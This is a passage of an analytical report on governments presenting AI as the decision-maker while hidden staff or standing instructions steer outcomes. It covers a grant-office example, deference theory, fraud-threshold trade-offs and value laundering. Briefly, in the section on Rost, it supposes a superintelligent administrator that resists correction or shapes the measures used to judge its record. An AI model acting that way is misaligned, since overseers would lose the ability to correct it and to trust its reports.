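# AI as the public face of authority: deference, concealed human control and accountability

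## How an AI can be the public face of decisions that humans make

A public body can present an artificial intelligence (AI) system as the authority that decides a matter, and ask people to accept the result on that basis, while the humans who make the decision, or who overrule or steer the system, remain hidden. People may then accept a decision because they believe a machine made it. If the decision is bad, they may never find the person who should answer for it.

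Suppose a city office gives hardship grants to residents who cannot pay for rent, heating or food. It receives 10,000 applications a year. The office tells residents on its website that an AI system decides every application, and it sends each decision letter in the system's name. Before the letters go out, staff review results and change 1,500 of them a year, turning some refusals into grants and reducing or cancelling some grants. The city never mentions these staff, so applicants do not know they exist.

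The *public face* of a decision is the person or system that appears to have made it. In the grant office, the AI is the public face of all 10,000 decisions. The *decider* is the person or system that actually determines the outcome of a case. The AI is the decider in 8,500 cases and a member of staff is the decider in the other 1,500, so the city's claim is false for 15 percent of applicants, and no applicant can tell whether she is one of them. An *overseer* is a human who can change, block or steer the system's outputs without deciding every case. The unnamed staff are overseers of the whole system, and a staff member who replaces the result of a case becomes its decider.

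The staff's 1,500 changes don't show how much control humans had over the decisions. If the staff read all 10,000 files, a human judged every application and agreed with the machine 8,500 times. If they opened only 1,600 files that a supervisor had picked out, nobody looked at most of the applications. To describe the office honestly, the city would have to report how many results the staff examine and how they choose them.

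### Whom the public sees and who decides

| The public sees | Who decides | What happens in the grant office |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The AI | The system's result goes out in its own name and nobody alters it |
| An AI | Humans | The letter carries the system's name, but an unnamed member of staff set the result |
| A human | The AI | A named official signs whatever the system produced |
| Both | Either or both, in stated roles | The letter explains that the system proposed a refusal and a named officer overturned it |

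In this report, an *AI front* is an arrangement in which the public sees an AI while the humans who decide or steer stay undisclosed. The grant office is a mixed case if each letter is judged separately, since the AI does settle most of them. But nobody outside can tell the 8,500 letters it settles from the other 1,500, so it makes sense to apply the label to the whole office.

The reverse problem is the rubber stamp, an official who signs the system's results without reading the files. The applicant meets a human, but the machine decides. She can at least question the official, who is named and could lose his job, although he may not know why the system refused her. The city can fix this by giving him the time and power to disagree, or by telling applicants about the machine. When an AI is the public face of a human decision, someone knows why the result changed, but the applicant cannot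 reach that person. Giving the staff more time would not help her. The city first has to admit that staff are involved.

Less extreme cases than the rubber stamp are probably common. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, points out that any judge can consult an AI while drafting an opinion and may not have to disclose it. This falls short of a rubber stamp because the judge still decides, but the parties to the case see only the judge. The essay also mentions a Colombian judge who publicly used an AI to help make a ruling in 2023, so that both the judge's role and the AI's were visible.

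Showing both is no guarantee of candour, though. "A human officer reviewed this decision" can be true of a three-second glance.

### Four depths of hidden control

Human control over individual cases can be direct or very remote. In its most direct form, an operator decides each case. The applicant describes her troubles in a chat window, a clerk in a back room reads the file and sets the sum, and the reply appears under the AI's name. The system contributes a brand and perhaps some of the wording. At twenty minutes a file, two full-time clerks could handle all 10,000 applications.

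An overseer with a veto is one step back from the decision. The AI produces a result for every application, and the overseer can stop it before it takes effect. The grant office described above works this way, except that its staff can write in their own result, while someone with only a veto can just send a refusal back for another look.

Humans also exert control at an earlier stage through *standing instructions*, which are rules, weights, thresholds or hidden prompts that they set in advance and that shape all of a system's outputs. Suppose the head of the office adds one sentence to the text that the system receives before every application, telling it to favour households with children when money runs short. She never opens a file, but her sentence applies to all 10,000 applications, including the 8,500 whose results no member of staff touches. Residents disagree about whether a pensioner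 in a cold flat should wait behind a family, and some writers use the term "value laundering" for passing off one answer as the machine's neutral finding.

Standing instructions can have effects their writers did not intend. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benefits rule that rejects anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule looks neutral and anyone can read it, yet it may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave. The paper also describes a wider shift, in which discretion that officials used to exercise case by case is now written into the code of rule-based software. Humans still exercise that discretion, but they do so earlier in the process, and they are different people, whom the applicant is less likely to meet.

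The most indirect form of control is over data, upkeep and replacement. The city chooses which past decisions the system learns from, which registers it can consult, when the supplier updates it and whether to keep it. If the system proves too generous for the budget, the city can retrain it on decisions from a stricter year or buy another one, without issuing any instruction to be stricter.

As control moves away from individual cases, it takes fewer people and leaves fewer traces in any one file, which can mislead auditors. A log of changed results would contain 1,500 entries for the grant office but would not mention the sentence about children. If the city then dismissed the staff and kept the sentence, the log would be empty. An auditor who relied on it might conclude that the AI now decides alone, although the head of the office would still be steering every case through that sentence.

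Every AI system has some standing instructions, and people have some control over its data and upkeep. In some systems, programmers write the rules. In systems that learn from data, people choose the examples, the goal that training rewards and the score an application needs to receive a grant. A large language model can also have leanings that nobody chose and that its developers may not know about, so human influence is often clumsy. But people still decide whether to test the model, whether to accept how it behaves and whether to connect it to the grant budget, and they can disconnect it later. Leaving a default in place is also a choice when someone can change it.

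"The AI decides" is therefore never a complete description, and finding humans behind a system is not in itself a scandal. What matters is what the public body discloses. Two cities might use identical software and the same sentence about children. The first publishes the sentence, the name of the official who wrote it and the conditions under which the city would replace the system. The second tells residents that the AI weighs every application independently. Only the second city is running an AI front, although humans steer both systems to the same extent.

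### Glycon, the Turk and the Wizard of Oz

People hid behind talking and thinking objects long before computers. In the second century CE, the satirist Lucian attacked one of them, Alexander of Abonouteichos, in *Alexander the False Prophet*. Alexander ran an oracle near the Black Sea and exhibited a large tame snake as the god Asclepius, under the name Glycon. The snake's body was real, but the head on display was painted linen, and horsehairs opened and closed its mouth. Alexander usually spoke for the god, but for some visitors the god appeared to speak for himself. According to the translation on Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, an accomplice outside the room talked into a tube of cranes' windpipes that ran through the false head.

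Alexander reserved these spoken oracles for officials and the rich. In the version that Perseids hosts, he gave one to the Roman commander Severian about invading Armenia. Severian invaded and lost his army and his life. According to Lucian, Alexander then replaced the oracle in his records with one that advised against the campaign. So the hidden speaker answered the most serious questions, and when the advice failed, people had no one to confront and no reliable record.

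How much of this happened is uncertain. Coins, gems and inscriptions confirm that the cult existed and show what Glycon looked like, but Lucian was almost the only witness, and he was hostile. ní Mheallaigh, in *Lucian's Alexander*, notes that scholars dispute his accuracy, and she treats the Alexander of the text as Lucian's literary creation. The trick is plausible enough. She finds a very similar account in Hippolytus, a slightly later Christian author who set out to expose magicians' methods. A footnote to the Perseus translation describes a much later wooden head that Thomas Irson showed to an English king. It seemed to answer questions in any language until someone caught a confederate with a speaking-tube in the next room.

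Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing Turk, first shown at the Habsburg court in 1770, looked like a reasoning machine. A life-size figure in Turkish dress sat behind a cabinet and played chess, usually well. Before a game, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors one after another to show clockwork and what seemed to be empty space. A human player inside moved out of view on a sliding seat as each door opened, then worked the figure's arm during the game. Later owners toured with it for decades. Many spectators suspected a trick but didn't know who was playing or how it was done. Showing them real machinery helped Kempelen hide the player. A city could similarly hide human control of its grants by publishing a technical diagram of the software that leaves out the staff who make the decisions.

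ní Mheallaigh begins her paper with a line from the 1939 film *The Wizard of Oz*, "Pay no attention to that man behind the curtain!" The same film gave its name to a research method. In a Wizard of Oz study, a participant types or talks to what looks like a working computer program, while a researcher in another room secretly composes some or all of the replies. Jeff Kelley, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, gave the method this name around 1980, when he was designing a calendar program that would understand ordinary English. Researchers use it to learn how people would talk to a machine before anyone has spent years building one. If participants knew about the human they would talk differently, and the results would be worthless.

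As in the grant office, an AI is in front and a human decides behind it. But here the participant has agreed to take part in a study, and normally an ethics committee has approved the deception beforehand, so someone independent knows about it from the start. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, researchers must explain any deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data. Mistakes in the wizard's replies also have minor consequences, such as a misunderstood date in a calendar program rather than the loss of a flat.

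The grant office meets none of these conditions. Its applicants did not agree to an experiment, no outsider knows about the staff, and the city has set no date for telling anyone. The office could try to imitate the researchers by revealing the 1,500 changes at the end of each year and reopening the cases. That would help a resident who can still use the money, but it would come too late for one whose landlord evicted her in March. A time limit on secrecy helps most when the people who kept the secret can still undo what they did under it.

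### AI systems with official roles

Governments have started to give AI systems formal positions. Albania has a virtual minister, Diella, and the United Arab Emirates has chosen the more modest role of adviser. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that from January 2026 a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*).

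It is hard to establish whether the system took its seat on time. Abu Dhabi Media Office's undated official page, *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of federal boards. Dubai Media Office's official account of a cabinet meeting that January, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet, reviews national achievements*, does not mention the system, but it names only the most senior people in the room, so the omission proves little.

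Better evidence comes from September 2026, when the cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisors. They assess the likely effects of proposals put to ministers and make recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. With that phrase, the office publicly acknowledged that the advisors' data is controlled, but it did not say who approves the sources or what they are. Emirati specialists interviewed by the state news agency WAM for *Emirati experts* (2026) stressed that the system would not replace ministers' judgment or accountability.

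On paper, then, the UAE shows both the AI and the humans. Its minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* (October 2026) that if something harms a citizen, the institution that deployed the AI agent is responsible, not the agent. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself.) He described a central system that logs the actions of every federal agent, and he called any decision that affects a person's livelihood a "red line". Read literally, that would keep an agent from deciding hardship grants.

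Officials in the UAE seem to be under pressure to rubber-stamp AI decisions. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* records that in April 2026 the government set out to move half of its sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", and that it will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the change. On 25 November the government unveiled FedAI, a shared platform for building such agents, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). An official assessed partly on speed has a reason to sign what the system recommends, and the citizen would still see the official's name on the decision.

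## When deference to an AI on questions of value is justified

To defer is to accept a judgment because of its source rather than because of one's own assessment of the reasons. People do this constantly and are mostly right to. A patient who defers to a radiologist about a shadow on a scan forms a belief, while a driver who stops when a police officer raises a hand only obeys. A public body that announces an AI's decision usually hopes people will both believe the decision is right and obey it.

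Suppose a grant office refuses a resident's application. The office wants her to believe that her income last quarter was above the limit. That is a question of fact, and she should believe a source that is right about such things more often than she is. The office also wants her to agree that a family with small children should come before a pensioner in a cold flat. That question is value-laden, because two people who know all the same facts can answer it differently if they care about different things. The office also wants her to treat the refusal as settled and stop asking for money. She can do that without accepting either claim, just as people obey courts whose judgments they think are wrong.

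Correctly assessing someone's income does not entitle anyone to that person's obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several things such an entitlement might involve: a justification for issuing and enforcing directives, a power to impose duties by issuing them, and a right to rule that subjects have a duty to respect. Software may be unable to hold any of these. *The Nature of Authority* defends the view that only personal and rationally competent beings issue authoritative directives. On that view, the city is the authority in the grant office and uses the AI as a tool.

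### Raz on replacing one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed one of the best-known accounts of when a person should submit to someone else's judgment about what to do. He called it the service conception because an authority earns its standing by serving the people it directs. Kirby stresses that Raz's account is about practical authority, which concerns action, and not an expert's authority over belief.

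In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) explains the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Before the ban, a member could weigh the fun of an inflatable slide against the danger to boats. If the board has legitimate authority, the ban replaces those considerations. It gives her a reason to leave the slide at home and a second reason not to act on the arguments for bringing it, because the board was supposed to have weighed them already. The second reason, which Raz calls "exclusionary", rules out competing reasons within the board's remit, however weighty they are.

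Raz thinks deference to an authority is justified when two conditions hold. The *normal justification thesis* requires that a person would likely comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The *independence condition* requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the best reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A computer that could pick a better spouse for someone than she could herself would meet the first condition but not the second.

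A caseworker in the grant office has a reason to send money where it relieves the most hardship. If caseworkers who follow the model do this more often than those who rely on their own reading of the files, the model passes the first test for them. The second test is harder because residents may reasonably want to choose between pensioners and families themselves, through their council, even if software would choose slightly better. Placani doubts that people can always settle such cases, since the value of better results and the value of deciding for oneself may have no common measure.

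Raz adds that a body has authority only if its subjects can know that it meets the conditions. Otherwise, he writes, belief in its authority is "haphazard". Placani objects that if people would do better by following a body's directives, they have a reason to act *as if* it were legitimate, which is weaker than a reason to believe that it is. Even if she is right, they still need grounds for thinking that they will do better by following the body, and those grounds must concern the body they are actually following.

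Others object that Raz's test is too easy to pass. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz (2003) complains that it does not deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* rates this objection above the more familiar one that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order, and *Raz on Authority and Democracy* likewise holds that legitimate authority depends partly on the morality of a government's procedures. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz himself considers a related criticism, that his theory overlooks a bond between government and governed created by consent or membership of a community. An AI administrator with an excellent record would be very like the expert dictator, since it might pass Raz's test on its results while the people it governs have no say.

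Quigley accepts Raz's aim but disputes his method. In *Against Deference to Authority*, he argues that people would get better results from obeying the law out of automatic habit, and breaking that habit when something looks wrong, than from excluding their own reasons altogether. His proposal suits dealings with an AI system, but it is only useful if people can notice when something is wrong.

### Treating an AI's output as one reason among others

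Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses the parallel problem of deferring to AI about what to believe. He allows that some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities", which are much better placed than the user to find the truth in a particular domain and can help her find it. He considers "AI preemptionism", the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for this view is that if a system has a better track record than the user, she will lower her accuracy whenever she mixes in her own opinion.

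Lange rejects this view because a system with a good record can still lack information that the user has. Because of that record, she may be tempted to assume that the system has already taken her information into account. He also worries that people who get most of their information through AI systems will struggle to notice when that information has become corrupted. And if a doctor abandons her own reasoning for a diagnosis that comes without reasons, she has no basis for reasoning further about the case.

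On the "total evidence" account he prefers, an AI's output is a contributory reason that the user adds to the reasons she already has. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if she has information that the system plausibly did not consider. Otherwise she should defer strongly. In routine cases she will usually reach the same conclusion as the preemptionist, but unlike the preemptionist, she still has her own reasons to rely on when something goes wrong.

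How much a person should defer to a source depends on how reliable it is. Suppose a grant applicant has good evidence that she qualifies and puts the chance at 80 percent, but is then refused. If the source of the refusal is right 92 percent of the time, both for applicants who qualify and for those who don't, the chance that she qualifies falls to about 26 percent (0.8 × 0.08, divided by the sum of 0.8 × 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.92). If the source is right only 60 percent of the time, the chance is still about 73 percent. In the first case she should probably look for help elsewhere, while in the second she should appeal.

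Lange writes about expert domains such as medical imaging, where a biopsy can later confirm or refute a reading, and he thinks few current systems would easily meet his standard. The standard is even harder to meet for questions of value, because no later test can show whether the pensioner should have waited. A city can measure how often its system agrees with past decisions or with a panel of judges, but then it has to defend its choice of decisions or judges. A system validated on income calculations is outside its domain when it ranks kinds of hardship.

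Deference to an AI on a question of value is easier to justify when someone entitled to settle the question has already done so. If a council has voted in public to put households with children first, and the model only applies that ranking to 10,000 files, the remaining work is close to factual. An auditor can check the model's work, and residents who oppose the ranking know which council members to vote against.

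### Whether people should take moral views on trust

Even if an AI had better moral judgment than most people, many philosophers would see something wrong with simply adopting its views. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who likes meat but has begun to suspect that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes him. If he is right, Eleanor now has a true belief from a good source, but she doesn't understand why it is true. She couldn't explain it to anyone or work out whether it also applies to oysters. When she avoids meat, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right. Asking her friend for directions to a restaurant would not raise the same objection.

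Defenders of moral deference reply that our moral mistakes harm other people. David Enoch makes this argument in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). If I am more likely to wrong someone by trusting my own judgment than by trusting yours, and I trust mine anyway for the sake of my moral understanding, I am risking her interests to improve myself. Deferring can also express good motives, since a person may ask for advice because she very much wants to do the right thing. She can keep thinking about the question after she defers, and may come to understand it later.

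The defenders' argument seems stronger when the person deferring has power over others. A caseworker should not practise her moral reasoning on people who are about to lose their homes if a better guide is available. But she needs evidence that the guide is better, and such evidence is scarce on questions of value. The critics' complaint also becomes more serious as deference spreads. Eleanor's inability to explain her diet has few consequences, but if nobody in a city can explain why pensioners wait behind families, nobody can notice when the policy stops making sense.

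Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman fear that as AI takes over decisions about hiring, loans and the allocation of resources, people will lose *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, because they acquire it only by exercising it. In *Against Moral Deference*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Yang (2026) replies that future artificial moral agents, which could choose their own ethical standards, could not bear responsibility, since on an Aristotelian view moral perception depends on feelings such as shame and pity. Yang concludes that humans could not hand moral judgment over to these agents, so they would have an incentive to stay involved and would keep exercising their practical wisdom.

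That incentive depends on people expecting to be held responsible for the result. It is weaker for a clerk whose name never appears and for a public that believes no human took part. People can still defer to an AI even though it can't bear responsibility. Yang also distinguishes artificial moral agents from systems that apply ethical standards set by their designers, who keep the moral responsibility. The grant office's model is the second kind, so a resident who defers to it about pensioners and families is largely deferring to the people who set its standards, whom she has never heard of.

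### The case for an AI administrator

An AI administrator would still have advantages. It could apply the same criteria to every file without getting tired, and it has no relatives among the applicants or hopes of promotion to sway its decisions. The city can also test it more thoroughly than it could test a human candidate, by running it on thousands of old files before it handles a live one, then running it again with the applicants' names changed to check for bias.

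*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay written for the effective altruism community, asks how anyone could ensure that a team of 20 people maintains 99.99 percent integrity, never taking a bribe or deliberately deceiving anyone. Few leaders would accept round-the-clock surveillance, but engineers could design an AI system to be constantly monitored from the start. The essay's percentages are aspirations, not measurements. It recommends using AI to advise and oversee officials, but not to replace top executives anytime soon.

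Some of the advantages need qualifying. Not every kind of AI is consistent. Lange notes that large language models can change their answers to a multiple-choice question when someone reorders the options, so a grant system built on one would need tests for this. A commenter on the governance essay argues that policymakers currently need thousands of bureaucrats to carry out their plans, which probably prevents some terrible ones. An AI with no ambitions would never resign in protest over such a plan, as a bureaucrat might.

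A defender of the AI administrator could add that citizens already defer to people they can't supervise. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota, who leads research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, describes a "paradigm of deference" in which voters express preferences every few years and officials make the daily decisions. Sorota argues that this habit makes the danger worse, because people used to handing over decisions may hand too many to systems that cannot acknowledge their dignity. The habit is also a weak argument for the AI administrator, because voters can remove the politicians who appoint and direct officials, even without understanding every decision.

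### Six conditions for an AI that governs

Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, examines a hypothetical superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with a limited role in government. Rost generously assumes that a constitution confines the system to a specified domain, humans can override or dissolve it, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it sincerely tries to do its job. He then applies six conditions, treating each as necessary.

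| Condition | What it requires | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible ground for its right to govern, beyond superior ability | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Others can see its reasoning, demand justifications and impose consequences | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it, restrict it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might remove, though this is contested |
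| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and control its power | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot, and its remit stays limited | Structural failure that better institutions might remedy |
| Institutional resilience | Government can carry on if the system fails | Structural failure that better institutions might remedy |

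The system fails on legitimacy because citizens could not follow its reasoning even with full access to it, and so could not judge whether its justifications were acceptable. Rost also invokes what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of inferring that someone who knows better has the right to command. Non-domination comes from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone *can* interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. A legal power to switch the system off would not prevent domination if nobody could tell when to use it.

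The system's success would undermine subsidiarity, because legislatures would keep giving it more tasks, emergencies would stretch its mandate, and the boundaries between policy areas are already blurred. The system also fails on resilience, because relying on one system for so much of the thinking creates a single point of failure.

The conditions Rost draws from democratic theory give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability because legislators can check inflation against a target and replace the bank's leaders. Rost uses this to answer the objection that such a test was bound to fail a ruler defined as beyond human comprehension. The varied results show that the conditions can distinguish between institutions, but they are a weaker answer for the superintelligence itself, because Rost's definition of it breaks an assumption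 all these theories share, that rulers and ruled have comparable minds.

Most of the argument does not carry over to a city's grant software, whose results a competent caseworker can check. A closer parallel is one of Rost's existing cases, COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American criminal sentencing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it but required warnings about its limitations. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but defendants could not examine how it worked because the developer claimed it as a trade secret. A grant office's use of hidden staff is just as easy to understand, and the city could disclose it in a paragraph.

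Rost thinks Raz's theory offers the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, because citizens could judge a system by its record without following its reasoning. They would need to be able to check the record independently, but a superintelligence might shape the measures they used. A city can make the record misleading by simpler means, such as advertising the model's test score while its staff write some of the decisions.

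### How designers invite deference

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that people are generally reluctant to accept AI as a moral decision-maker. A public body that wants people to defer to an AI on moral questions therefore has to encourage them to do so, and it can do much of this through design.

The simplest way a government can suggest that an AI is entitled to decide is to give it a title, as Albania did when it called Diella a "minister". People associate words like "minister" and "judge" with offices whose holders have that entitlement, but no accuracy test could establish it. A human face and voice draw on habits people have formed with one another, such as assuming that a speaker has listened and means what she says. They also suggest a single speaker, which is misleading if a program wrote one paragraph and a clerk the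 next.

Confident wording removes a useful warning. Human experts hesitate, qualify their claims and sometimes contradict themselves, and listeners adjust their trust in response. Lange argues that AI systems lack these signs of failure, so users find it harder to notice when they should stop trusting the output. He supports this with argument rather than experiments, and the claim is too sweeping for today's chatbots, which can express doubt at length. Whether they do so is a design choice. The grant office could print "this was a close case" on some letters. If it sends everyone the same firm paragraph, an applicant who narrowly missed out will feel as hopeless as one who was never eligible.

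The office can also hide dissent and make appeals difficult, which deprives applicants of two of the signals that Lange's account relies on. One of his grounds for withholding deference is that a comparably reliable authority disagrees. A member of staff disagrees with the model in 1,500 cases a year, but the applicants never find out. Another ground is that the user knows something the system didn't consider. An applicant who lost her job last week has such information, but she can't submit it without an appeal form.

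Features such as a dignified title or a warm voice don't make an AI system's decisions any better. Even the essay in favour of AI-assisted governance concedes that people may become too deferential if they take AI involvement as proof that an institution is trustworthy, and calls overselling such tools "deeply irresponsible".

### Why concealed changes undermine the reasons for deferring

If the city defends its AI by pointing to the model's virtues while staff secretly change some results, the following argument applies.

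1. A person is warranted in deferring to a source only because of features that the source really has and that she has good grounds to believe it has.
2. The features that the city cites, namely consistency, freedom from relatives and ambitions, and tested accuracy, are features of the model.
3. A result that staff have secretly changed comes from their judgment and lacks those features.
4. The applicant cannot tell changed results from unchanged ones.
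5. So the city's reasons do not warrant her deference to the decision in her letter, even if the decision is a good one.

The first premise is close to Raz's requirement that subjects be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. It doesn't imply that the applicant is foolish. Placani, drawing on the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, points out that a false belief can explain what someone did, and may excuse it, but doesn't justify it. The applicant who trusts the letter has an excellent excuse, because the city misled her. If the decision turns out to be good, that is luck and wouldn't justify her trust.

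The city has given the applicant no reason to believe that its staff have virtues of their own that would count against the third premise, and has not even told her that they exist. The staff may know the neighbourhood, or spot a forged payslip that the model would accept, but they might also favour their own relatives.

An applicant who knew that 85 percent of the letters carry the model's own result could still give hers considerable weight. The concealment prevents her from working out how much. Even if her letter is one of the 8,500 that carry the model's result, her belief that it does is true partly by luck.

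The argument also has little effect on her duty to obey. If the city is legally entitled to divide the fund, its refusal may bind her whoever wrote it, just as a tax bill is binding whichever clerk prepared it. In that case her duty rests on the city's entitlement, and a better model would not strengthen it. The argument does affect her belief that the refusal was correct, and so her decision whether to appeal.

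### When the hidden staff improve the results

The city might answer that the model and staff together work better than the model alone, so applicants have good reason to rely on the combination. Suppose the model alone would get 92 percent of 10,000 applications right, and staff change a random 15 percent of its results. A result counts as right if an independent panel would accept it, so more than one sum of money can be right for the same household.

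The 8,500 unchanged results include 7,820 right ones. If the staff are right in 60 percent of the cases they change, they add 900, and the office as a whole is right in 87.2 percent of cases. If they are right 98 percent of the time, they add 1,470, and the total is 92.9 percent. In general,

accuracy of the whole = 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × *r*,

where *r* is the share of changed cases that are right. The staff help only if *r* is above 92 percent. Perfect staff would raise the total to 93.2 percent, a gain of 1.2 points, while staff who were always wrong would lower it to 78.2 percent, a loss of 13.8 points. An applicant who somehow learned the model's score and the share of changes, but not *r*, could place the accuracy of her letter only somewhere in that 15-point range.

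Assuming that staff change results at random underestimates them. (It would underestimate them even more if each case had only one right answer, because a change could then help only where the model had erred, and at most 8 percent of random changes could be right.) Real staff would look for cases in which the model tends to fail. Suppose the 1,500 results they change include 600 of the model's 800 errors. The unchanged results then contain only 200 errors. If the staff get 90 percent of their own cases right, the office gets 9,650 results right, or 96.5 percent, compared with 92 percent for the model alone.

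The objection is serious because a combined system can deserve more deference than the model inside it. If the city tested the letters it actually sends and published a figure of 96.5 percent, applicants would have a sound reason to rely on them. But that reason would apply to the combined system, so the city would have to stop using the model's 92 percent as its evidence. It would also have to repeat the test when staff left or their instructions changed.

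Even an honest accuracy figure for the whole office would not show that its decisions are free of favouritism. If a clerk sold 50 approvals in a year, those approvals would make up half a percent of the results, and the office could still report an accuracy of around 96 percent. An applicant who trusts the office because a machine has no one to favour would be relying on an impartiality that the test did not measure.

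## Human value choices presented as the machine's own

A city that uses AI only for technical work such as catching fraud still has to make value choices. Whether a claim is honest is a question of fact, but no model can tell honest claims from false ones every time, so someone has to decide how many honest people the city may accuse for each fraud it catches.

### Four wrongful accusations for one more fraud

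Suppose 200 of the grant office's 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A model gives each claim a suspicion score, and the office accuses every applicant whose claim scores above a threshold.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 500 | 150 |
| Frauds caught | 160 | 90 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 110 |
| People wrongly accused | 340 | 60 |
| Claims classified correctly | 96.2% | 98.3% |

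The low threshold flags 350 more claims than the high one. Of these, 70 are fraudulent and 280 are not, so the office wrongly accuses four more people for each additional fraud it catches. The average across all 500 claims flagged at the low threshold is about two wrongful accusations per fraud, which makes the effect of lowering the threshold look milder than it is.

No statistical test can show whether four to one is acceptable. If a fraudulent claim costs the city €1,200 on average, the low threshold saves another €84,000, and a city that chooses it to save money is acting as though a wrongful accusation did less than €300 of harm. An applicant who spent two months without heating while investigators cleared her name would probably put the figure higher. The city treasurer might answer that money lost to fraud would otherwise go to honest families. They could disagree about the threshold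 even if they agreed on every number in the table.

Choosing the more accurate setting is still a value judgment, because a plain accuracy score counts a missed fraud and a wrongful accusation as equally bad. The high threshold classifies more claims correctly than the low one. An office that flagged nobody would also beat the low threshold, since it would classify 98 percent of claims correctly, but it would catch no fraud. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which examines the values that machine-learning researchers express in their papers, concludes that even "technical" values such as accuracy are not politically neutral.

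It may be hard to find out who chose the four-to-one rate. The supplier may have shipped the software with a default threshold. A data scientist may have kept the setting that did best on a test, or a manager may have asked for 500 flags because the investigators can read 500 files a year. None of them needed to think about how bad it is to accuse someone wrongly. The office tells applicants by letter that its system has found irregularities, so they have no reason to suspect that anyone chose a rate.

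Staff who review the flagged claims can't solve this problem. They can clear an innocent applicant, but they can't tell from her file that she wouldn't have been flagged under a different threshold. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to visible results when people settled the important trade-offs earlier, in the design. He distinguishes administrative errors, such as bad calibration, from political ones, in which no one with the proper authority defined and approved a trade-off. By that standard, an unapproved four-to-one rate is a political error even if the software works perfectly. Residents will complain to their council members, who may never have heard of the threshold.

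### Value laundering

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses the term *value laundering* for passing off contestable value judgments as technically neutral. He warns that AI systems can provide cover for choices that ought to go through a democratic process, such as how much weight to give different factors and what error rates to tolerate. He would require agencies to explain such choices on the record.

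Under this definition, a value choice can be harsh without being laundered. If the council debated the threshold, voted for a four-to-one ratio and published the figure, residents might call the policy cruel, but the city would have hidden nothing. A lenient choice can also be laundered. If an office quietly set the high threshold and described the 110 missed frauds as a limit of the technology, it would be presenting a decision about public money as a technical fact.

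Caputo sorts administrative work into three types. The first is handling claims, such as benefits claims, where officials apply fairly fixed criteria to many cases. The second is writing technical rules, such as air-quality standards, which combines scientific evidence with policy. The third is making decisions that are mainly conflicts of value, such as privacy against security. He expects AI to help most with the high-volume claims but thinks it shouldn't decide the conflicts of value, because a technical system cannot provide democratic legitimacy.

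The fraud threshold doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Checking grant claims is high-volume work, where AI looks safest, but setting the threshold is the kind of choice Caputo reserves for democratic institutions. He would probably agree, since he lists error rates among the value-laden settings. A city therefore can't sort its AI projects into technical and political ones by subject, and has to look for the value choices inside the routine ones.

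### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a related wrong, in which someone uses a technology or process to avoid answering for what they have done. They compare it to money laundering, where a criminal mixes illicit cash with a legitimate business's income.

The first example involves no technology. A university department chair has the authority to abolish a subject and wants to, but she fears the anger of the colleagues who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee she knows will abolish the subject. When her colleagues complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

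An agent launders its agency, on their definition, when all five of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is morally responsible with respect to some domain.
2. The agent ensures that some process, person or entity has some causal responsibility with respect to that domain.
3. The agent ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as relevance, neutrality or reliability, to the actions of that process, person or entity. It may do so explicitly or implicitly.
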